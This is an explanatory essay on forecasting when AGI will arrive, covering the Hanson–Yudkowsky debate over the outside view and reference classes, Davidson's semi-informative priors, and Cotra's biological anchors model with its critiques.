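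In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson answered that nobody can sort similarities into deep and superficial ones without a purpose in mind. A hammer and a mask may have similar colors and textures, which matters a great deal to someone choosing wall decorations but is irrelevant to how hard they are to carry in a tool kit. Hanson thought the useful concepts for understanding the creation of machine minds came from economic research on innovation and growth, and that by those standards farming and industry were relevantly similar to it. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimization, meaning processes that search for better designs, such as evolution and human engineering.

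Hanson is right that relevance depends on the question, but that makes his own reference class, economic history, harder to defend for some questions than for others. It is a natural guide to how fast output might grow after a major invention, but much less relevant to how many research problems stand between current systems and AGI, which is what most people want to know when they ask for a date.

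### Using "outside view" to end an argument

Yudkowsky also objected to how people used the outside view in debate. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) begins with the sort of evidence that made the method popular. Students who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished about three days before. For a task like this, people predict better if they ignore their plans and ask when they finished last time.

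Yudkowsky imagines records of hundreds of homework assignments. A new student says she planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She expects to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster can reasonably predict one day early and stop listening to her reasons for thinking otherwise. The old cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, like balls from the same barrel, and the same causes probably affect all of them.

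*The Outside View isn't magic*, a LessWrong post, explains why past cases help so much with plans. Comparing a project with similar projects reveals factors the planner left out, and comparing the planner's earlier estimates with the results reveals optimism. As people gain experience, they tend to correct the omissions but remain optimistic. The student's records reveal both problems. Hanson's growth eras contain no earlier forecasts, so they cannot show whether people who reason about the details of a coming transition are biased, or in which direction.

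Yet Yudkowsky thought Hanson was using the method's success on everyday plans to discourage people from adjusting his estimate. Another LessWrong user, taw, went further and dismissed the singularity because it belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose past cases to compare with, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to continue roughly as before will look foolish.

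He called this "reference class tennis". Each side picks its own reference class, and nothing in the classes shows which one is right. If an AI system rapidly improves itself, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that the change resembled the invention of agriculture. If nothing happens, they will say that the prediction resembled a failed prophecy. Nobody can tell which similarity matters until the event is over, when it is too late for the forecast to be useful.

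In the comments, Hanson denied that he had tried to stop anyone from arguing. He said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and offered much more than one extrapolation. He also saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and suggested that both sides discuss how reliable their concepts were and how well those concepts had worked before. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but maintained that the 2008 post was an attempt to do so. A third commenter usefully distinguished refusing to hear an argument from warning that arguments of that kind are usually weak.

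Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and accept vague predictions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't provide the date or probability that many decisions need. Vague predictions are also hard to score, so people who make them get little of the feedback that helps forecasters improve.

### Dropping the term

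Eleven years later, the dispute had turned to the terms themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier urged people to use outside views far more, wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk post against the term "outside view". From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed eight things that people called an outside view and seven that they called an inside view. The first list included extrapolating a trend, deferring to surveys of experts, averaging several methods by intuition, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists.

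Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. His main objection doesn't depend on that figure. The outside view had earned a good reputation in experiments and forecasting tournaments, and people were using that reputation to justify methods those studies had not tested. For instance, someone might double their estimate for AGI "on the outside view" because projects usually run late. They would have chosen the factor of two by intuition instead of checking how late similar projects had been.

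Kokotajlo also reported hearing that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capabilities), so forecasters must rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because an outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He proposed that people name their method, such as "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation", "deference" or "wild guess". People can misuse these labels too, and Yudkowsky pointed out that some already call a loose analogy a reference class.

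Two people who reviewed the post later defended the term "outside view". One said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions. This reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes abandoning those words. They thought briefly setting a word aside can clarify an argument, but saw no reason to do so permanently. They also recalled that demands to "taboo" the term had tended to make conversations worse. The other reviewer agreed that "outside view" made Hanson's growth model sound stronger than it was, but still found the distinction useful. On this reading, people look for patterns when they take an outside view and for mechanisms when they take an inside view, and neither approach is automatically better.

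Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by the original proposal. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how people behave in conversation, and he suggested a poll to settle it. This disagreement matters very little for judging a forecast, because everyone involved agreed that it helps to ask what someone means by "outside view". If they mean a reference class, the next questions are which one and why.

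### Testing a reference class

Forecasters can guard against some of these problems by choosing the class before they look up its base rate. In a 2005 mailing list exchange, Hanson suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else resembled it, then counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Since no ready-made list existed, Hanson would also have had to decide which cases counted, and the answer he expected could have influenced each decision.

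To reduce bias in choosing past cases, a forecaster can write down which cases qualify, where to find them and what outcome to measure, then ask someone else to collect the data. This prevents people from switching to a different set of cases when they dislike the result. It works less well for famous cases, because everyone already knows that the moon landing succeeded and that commercial fusion power doesn't exist yet. The forecaster may also choose a poor set of cases, even when the choice is made before the data is collected.

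A forecaster should also say what cause the past cases share with the target, as Bartha's account of analogy requires. Hanson did this for another of his conclusions, that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality and that no AI in a basement would take over the world. He argued that the groups that started earlier transitions had gained a smaller advantage each time, partly because people had become better at sharing information, which let others catch up. A commenter replied that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers. Because Hanson had named a cause, the commenter could give a reason it might not apply to AI.

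Stating a cause exposes comparisons that rest only on a shared label, but it doesn't prove that the cause is real, because people can invent a plausible mechanism for almost any class of cases. A forecaster who demands a full causal explanation may make the opposite mistake and reject a similarity that turns out to matter, as the history of neural networks shows.

Leaving out failures can distort a base rate more than any other mistake. Suppose a forecaster lists 12 famous technologies and finds that 6 of them arrived within 20 years of the first serious attempt, so the base rate appears to be 50%. If another 36 serious attempts had produced nothing after 20 years, the true rate would be 6 out of 48, or 12.5%. Kahneman's textbook team would have made the same mistake if Fox had remembered only the teams that finished.

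To avoid counting only successes, a forecaster can start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as a set of research goals from a particular year. Even that list will miss some failures that nobody wrote down. For Hanson's eras, it isn't clear what would count as a failed transition. Iron production and trade grew rapidly in China under the Song dynasty, about a thousand years ago, without starting an industrial revolution. A list of successful transitions omits such episodes, so we can't use it to estimate how often a promising start fails to become a transition.

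A forecaster can also try several reference classes and report every result. If three classes give a 2%, 10% and 40% chance of AGI within ten years, the average is 17%, but a reader who sees only the average won't know how much depends on the choice of class. Showing the spread makes it harder to hide a convenient choice, but someone can still add classes that favor one side. For example, adding three near-copies of the 40% class would raise the average to 29% without adding any real evidence.

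The spread is also not a confidence interval, because all the classes may be wrong in the same way, as the older products used for comparison were in Goodwin and colleagues' sales forecasts. Classes drawn from the history of technology could all mislead in the same way if AI systems come to do most of the research themselves.

Testing a reference class on easier questions gives some protection against shared errors. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes Hanson's advice to be wary of concepts invented for the distant future and to insist that they first prove useful on nearer questions. A forecaster who thinks AI progress resembles progress in another field could use that field to predict next year's benchmark results, then check the predictions. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the comparison over a year or two, but they would be much weaker evidence about AGI if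 reaching it depends on abilities the benchmarks don't measure.

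## Turning past cases into a yearly chance of success

After choosing past cases, a forecaster still has to turn them into a probability. For AGI, the most thorough attempt is Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a body of evidence, here everything known about how AI systems work and what they can do. Davidson calls his prior "semi-informative" because it uses just a few facts, such as how long AI researchers have been trying, how fast their efforts have grown and how comparable projects have fared. Most of his figures give the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

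### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises in a row don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the observed frequency is 100%. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that an observer who has seen nothing yet should consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the observed frequency after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

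For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and so far every trial has failed. After n failed years, Laplace's rule gives the chance of success in the next year as

1 / (n + 2)

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, there had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

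65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives implausibly high chances of success when applied at the start, although this result looks reasonable. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within a decade, since the chance of failing ten years in a row would have been 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. Ambitious research projects almost never go that well. The mistake also affects the forecast for 2036, because the 64 failures are the only thing in the calculation that counts against success.

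The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

People often use a version of Laplace's rule, without naming it, when they say that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Davidson's counterexample is a building that went up a month ago. We don't expect it to come down next month, because we know how long other buildings stand.

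### A more realistic starting chance

Davidson's repair is to use that kind of knowledge. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, p, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, by looking at other projects. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

If p is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's preferred value is 1/300, which gives 1/364 for 2021. The same cancelling as before gives the chance of success at some point in the next k years:

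k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

From 2021 to 2036, k is 16 and n is 64, so the chance is 16/379, or about 4%. The table shows the chance for other values of p.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 50 years of 1956 | Within 100 years | By 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 9% | 1.5% |
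| 1/3000 | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |

The two middle columns are the easiest way to judge a value of p. Few people have a useful opinion on how likely AGI was in 1957, but they can compare AI with other fields and ask how often such a field reaches one of its main goals within a century. Choosing p this way also removes the problem with trial length. If the chance over 20 years stays fixed at, say, 10%, switching from yearly to monthly trials lowers the chance of success per trial but barely changes the forecast.

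The yearly chance falls over time, as the average hazard rate does in a class that mixes easy goals with hard ones. How quickly it should fall depends on how confident the forecaster was at the start. Davidson represents this confidence with a number of "virtual successes", like the imaginary sunrise in Laplace's problem. The formulas above assume one virtual success. If p is 1/100 and 100 years go by without success, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought that ten made the change too small and a tenth made it too large, and preferred values between a half and one. With p at 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success, only slightly lower than the 4.2% with one.

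The start date also matters little, within reason. If the count begins in 2000, the 4.2% becomes 4.8%. If it begins in 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols, it becomes 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would reduce it to 0.2%, but technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so a year then should count for less than a year now. Davidson tried three ways of correcting for this, which made the millennia before 1956 equivalent to 139 to 220 modern years and gave a chance of about 3% by 2036.

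Decades of failure are therefore a weaker argument against AGI than people often suppose. They are a good reason to doubt anyone who expected quick success, since 64 failures lower Laplace's starting chance from 1/2 to 1/66. But they lower a starting chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. A forecaster who uses this model and gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must already have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

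(A widely read explainer, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That is his chance for the whole period from 2021 to 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made the chance by 2036 about 15%.)

### The four classes

Davidson used four reference classes to choose p, including some that he expected to suggest high values and some that he expected to suggest low ones. The summary published by Open Philanthropy gives these limits and weights:

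| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/1000 | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
| Other ambitious technologies now in development | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
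| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | 25% | Least |

For the class with the most weight, Davidson listed 11 achievements that had taken a median of 75 years. He also pointed to fields that had moved quickly, such as medicine, where treatments for infections were primitive in 1900 but scientists had introduced most of today's classes of antibiotics by 1962. On this basis he thought AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which gives the limit of 1/1000. The full report also gives a looser limit of 1/3000, a "conservative" estimate of 1/300 and an "optimistic" one of 1/50.

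These figures depend heavily on how many failures are missing from the list. If the 11 achievements were the whole class, half of all such goals would succeed within 75 years, p would be 1/76, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 10%. If there were also two similar goals that nobody reached for each achievement, only a sixth of the class would succeed within 75 years, p would be about 1/376, and the chance by 2036 would be 3.5%. Davidson knew the list was biased toward successes and meant his conservative estimate to allow for this. By the same arithmetic, choosing 1/300 means assuming about three missing failures for every two successes. That ratio may be about right, but it is a guess, and a count of actual failures would be much better.

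Davidson estimated a yearly chance of transformation from two past cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumed that a transformation is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%. His estimates for 1957 range from 1/130 to 1/40, depending on how much technological progress he assumed over all of history. They are this high because most of that progress is recent. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so its yearly chance should be no higher than these estimates. Counting four past transformations instead of two would double this limit.

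The third class is a check on the method. Many fields have ambitious goals, and if a forecaster gave each of them a generous chance, the total would imply implausibly many world-changing inventions. Davidson assumed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in the next ten years. That works out to a chance of less than 1/200 a year for each technology, and a starting chance of 1/100 a year falls to 1/200 after a century of failure. He put little trust in the exact numbers.

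Mathematical conjectures had the best data, which came from a study by the research group AI Impacts of how long conjectures had stayed open. The study predates AI systems settling conjectures themselves. Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The four classes rarely combined good data with close similarity to building AGI.

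Davidson combined the three classes without a formula, settling on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single number. Two of the classes supply only an upper limit and the most heavily weighted one mainly supplies a lower limit, so any value in the range is consistent with all three. Choosing 1/300 therefore meant judging that AGI had about a one in four chance of arriving within a century of 1956. He described all the arguments for it as "fairly weak" and thought that someone could reasonably differ on the exact numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three in either direction would put the chance of AGI by 2036 as low as 1.6% or as high as 9%.

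Testing such judgments on older technologies would help show whether they are reliable. Davidson suggested collecting the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying his method to them, and checking whether the probabilities matched what happened. He left this for future research, so his report explains the method but gives no track record for it.

### Counting effort instead of years

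So far each calendar year has counted as one trial, no matter how many people were working on AI. Davidson then measured trials by effort, so that a year in which the field grows quickly counts for more.

He started from a standard economic model of research, in which

rate of progress = constant × number of researchers × (level of technology)^φ

The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. As long as φ is below 1, which the history of research supports, exponential growth in total research produces exponential growth in technology. If φ is 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in total research yields about 2% better technology. Davidson then assumed that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every 1% increase in total research also has the same chance. Returns therefore diminish as a field grows, because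 an extra thousand years of researchers' work is a smaller percentage increase when more research has already been done.

In the US, the effective number of researchers across all fields grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Davidson treated this as the normal rate, at which one trial happens each year. He put the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers over two decades. At that rate there are about 2.5 trials a year, which makes about 160 failed trials from 1957 to 2020 and another 40 by 2036. With p still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

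40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

Multiplying the trials by 2.5 multiplies the chance by less than 2.5, because the past then contains more failures as well. The result also depends on the growth rate. Growth estimates in Davidson's sources ranged from 3% a year, which gives a 3% chance by 2036, to 21%, which gives 11%.

For computation, Davidson counted increases in the largest amount anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To compare this with research, he used an OpenAI finding about a standard image recognition test. Over seven years, better methods had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in the same period, so he assumed that doubling research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. That gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run cost $100 million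 by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

The lower spending assumption soon proved too low. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Developers had therefore passed Davidson's figure for 2036 about 13 years early.

Davidson's central estimate with computation was 15%, which is higher than either number alone would imply. He reached it by averaging this method with three others that, like Ajeya Cotra's model, use the computation of the human brain or of evolution as an anchor. He acknowledged that this departs somewhat from the spirit of his report. For a strict outside view, about 10% is probably a better estimate.

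| How Davidson measured effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For the combined central estimate, Davidson gave each of the three measures a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then shifted the weights toward the versions of the model that had assigned a higher probability to failure by 2020. For example, suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%, because a first-trial probability of 1/10 made so many failures very unlikely. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

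The range from 1% to 18% comes from different choices of assumptions and is not a confidence interval. The low end combines several cautious choices, including a p of 1/1000, no weight on computation and a 20% starting chance that AGI is impossible, while the high end combines several bold ones, including a p of 1/100 and a strong preference for starting the count in 2000. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and other people using the same model would get other ranges.

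### What the reviewers said

Davidson published three academic reviews with his replies. Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for them. Anyone who reads only Davidson's headline figures could miss the assumptions that matter most, because the mathematics is simple and the results depend mostly on choices such as which past technologies to list.

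The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thought the report was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He objected mainly to its ending with a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%, so the number doesn't show how much each of them knows. Halpern preferred to keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and to choose the action that would leave the least regret if one of the less favored probabilities turned out to be right.

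In reply, Davidson worked out an example in which this changes the decision. In one of five equally plausible forecasts, AGI is near, and in the other four it is far away. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is therefore worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who goes by the average doesn't invest. But investing can turn out worse than the alternative by at most 1, while not investing can turn out worse by 2, so someone who wants to limit regret does invest. Davidson agreed that his way of combining forecasts suits only people who go by the average. He had chosen it because it was the simplest place to start.

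Halpern also doubted that the model would work for a field that changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, for instance, the chances should change after each one. In his reply to the third review, by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson discussed at length whether it makes sense to treat AI research as a series of separate trials with the same chance of success.

His main defense was that more realistic models give similar answers. He tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and adjusted each one so that the chance of AGI within 100 years of 1956 stayed at 25%. With one achievement the chance by 2036 is 4.2%, with two it is 5.4%, and with a hundred it is 6.9%. The chance goes up because success in the first few decades becomes less likely, which leaves more of the 25% for later.

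The model gives similar answers with or without stages only because it leaves out how many of the achievements are still missing. Davidson showed elsewhere in the report how much that number matters. Under Laplace's rule, if one achievement is missing after 64 years, the chance of reaching it by 2036 is 20%. If three independent ones are missing, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So requiring Halpern's three breakthroughs would change the forecast a lot for anyone who knew how many had already happened.

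### Whether a "first trial" means anything

A commenter on the LessWrong edition of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, made a harsher version of this objection and called the model useless. They argued that, in hindsight, attempts at any invention had almost no chance of success until the necessary knowledge and materials were available, and then success became nearly inevitable. On this view, there is no clear "first trial", and we can't infer the chances of later trials from the first one's chance of success.

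Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and each had about the same small chance of working. If he had tried carbonized cotton thread earlier, he would have succeeded earlier. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last stage of the invention. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. By the early 19th century, experimenters could produce electric light that was expensive and didn't last, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's. A constant chance may describe Edison's search, but not the whole history of attempts.

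The critic is right about the history, and probably about AI in 1957. But Davidson's forecast doesn't depend on success having been possible in the first year. A p of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance within a century, which makes sense even if success was impossible in the first 20 years. In an appendix, Davidson suggests reading the model this way, as a probability distribution over the total effort required, without any trials. He also suggests that anyone who thinks the first ten years had no chance could start counting in 1966. With p unchanged, this raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

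If inventions have a threshold after which success comes quickly, as the light bulb may have had, the yearly chance of success is far below the average before the threshold and far above it afterward. A forecaster who can't tell which side AI is on may reasonably use the average, but it will be badly wrong in almost every year. To do better, they would have to look at the state of the technology, which means taking an inside view.

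### Six more years without AGI

Davidson's figures start from the end of 2020. Counting 2026, AI researchers have gone 70 years without AGI, so with p at 1/300, the chance for the next year has fallen from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance for the next 16 years has fallen from 4.22% to 4.16%. These changes are small because six more years without AGI had a 98% chance under the model.

The forecast for 2036 has fallen by more, from 4.2% to 2.6%, but nearly all of that drop is because ten years remain instead of 16. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number has kept growing by 11% a year, the chance by 2036 has fallen from 8% to 5%. Davidson calculated in advance that his combined estimate would similarly drop from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025.

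Davidson made that calculation because he thought the model's near-term forecasts were too high. AI systems in 2020 were so far from AGI that a well-informed person could probably rule it out for the next few years, but the model could not take this into account. It deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what AI researchers expect. Davidson excluded these because judgments about how far we have come toward AGI are difficult and error-prone, and he wanted to know what the other evidence suggests without them.

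By 2026, the same omission probably makes the forecast too low. Patel describes how AI systems became far better at mathematics between 2023 and 2026, but Davidson's model counts each of those years equally as a failure. Its probability of AGI by 2036 therefore fell during a period of very rapid progress.

Leaving out the details also makes it hard to distinguish one goal from another. In principle, a forecaster would choose a different p for grandmaster-level chess than for AGI. But the choice depends on vague classes such as "ambitious technology", and Davidson admits that it might not change if someone made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder to meet. For goals with a good measure of progress, he recommends a different method. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, grew steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend.

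Davidson meant his result as a starting point that other evidence would raise or lower. Suppose a forecaster starts from his 4.6% and decides that the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is coming later or never. The odds of AGI by 2036 rise from about 1:21 to about 10:21, which is a probability of 33%. To reach 50%, the progress would have to be about 21 times as likely. The four reference classes don't determine whether the right number is 2, 10 or 50, so two people who agree on every step of Davidson's model could still have very different forecasts.

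## Using the brain and evolution as measures of difficulty

In Davidson's 2021 model, each unit of effort has some chance of producing AGI, but the model doesn't estimate the total effort required. Other forecasters have estimated this total from either the computation that a human brain performs or the computation that evolution took to produce one, because the brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence.

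### Computers as fast as a brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He based this on the retina, whose computations scientists understood unusually well. Supercomputers were on course to reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then. Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which arrived in 2008.

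Human-level AI did not follow, and a mistake about the brain's speed can't easily explain why. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early. To move the date from 2010 to 2026, Moravec's figure would have to be about 1,600 times too low. He also estimated only the computation needed to run a mind. Modern AI systems need far more computation for training, but most AI programs in 1988 had no large training phase, so he had little reason to include one.

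The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 operations a second at standard precision, so his hardware forecast was too optimistic by a factor of a few hundred. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI systems mostly use. His separate forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still unresolved.

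### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a much more detailed forecast, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the calculation. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as roughly one arithmetic operation, giving 10^15 operations a second. Plausible estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra assumed that an AI system would need ten times the central figure, partly because natural systems usually outperform human designs. A supercomputer in Japan was already fast enough to run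 such a system, so the obstacle was training it.

A model of that size would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10^11 in OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Cotra estimated that training it would take roughly 10^30 operations times its "horizon" in seconds. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A gambler learns the result of a slot machine pull in a second, while a company's founder may wait ten years to learn whether a decision was good. Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor.

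Three other anchors were based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. The table gives the median for each, as summarized by Epoch AI, and the weights, as reported by Alexander.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | An AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, one second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
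| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. (Epoch AI reverses the weights for the short and long horizons. Either way, the middle of the distribution falls in the medium-horizon range.)

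The figure for evolution is the product of 10^16 seconds, 10^20 animals alive at any time, and 10^5 operations per second for each animal. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals barely affect the total.

The lifetime figure shows how much judgment went into the anchors. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 in total. OpenAI had already used about 10^23 to train GPT-3, so this figure implied that transformative AI would take only about ten times as much computation. Cotra considered that implausible. She adjusted the anchor based on what existing AI systems could do and how human designs compare with natural ones, and the resulting distribution has a median of 10^28, which is 10,000 times higher.

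### From computation to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Training a model to the medium-horizon anchor would therefore have cost $300 quadrillion, or about 3,500 times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.32 a year.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year.
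- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, a factor of about 1.32 a year.

Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 2.5 a year. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so doubling either one doubles it. The time until a developer can reach an anchor is

years = orders of magnitude to cross / log₁₀(yearly growth)

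where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. From GPT-3's 10^23 to 3 × 10^34 is about 11.5 orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.5-fold covers 0.4 of an order a year, so the crossing takes 29 years and ends in 2049.

Cotra's full model had faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later, and it limited spending on one training run to 1% of the largest economy's output. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra described her 2020 conclusion as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. When she first released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still changing and that she had concentrated on the structure.

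### Whether computation is the right thing to compare

Yudkowsky thought the method was wrong however carefully anyone chose the numbers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. We reject that argument because we know that brains get their energy from food and spend it pumping ions through cell membranes, while chips run current through transistors. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems differ just as much in how they use computation. He thought the comparison of computation seems more plausible only because we know less about how either of them turns computation into intelligence, and that this ignorance is no reason to think the two are related.

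In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power has a trend that is easy to graph. Evolution provides the one biological data point about how much is needed, and it produced brains without any knowledge of how to build them.

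Alexander illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist uses its size as an anchor for how long a ship must be. The largest ship in 1858 is 200 meters long, and ship lengths double every 18 years. Reaching the 350,000 meters he assumes for the moon takes 10.8 doublings, which gives a date of 2052. The arithmetic is correct, but spaceflight depended on understanding rockets, not on the length of ships.

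Cotra did include a term for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that AI researchers would switch to methods that use computation in an entirely different way, which a steady rate of improvement can't represent. When he applied her rate to the past, it seemed to imply that someone using only 2006 techniques could have built a program that played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used about a decade later. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and adding computation to existing methods did not produce that kind of performance.

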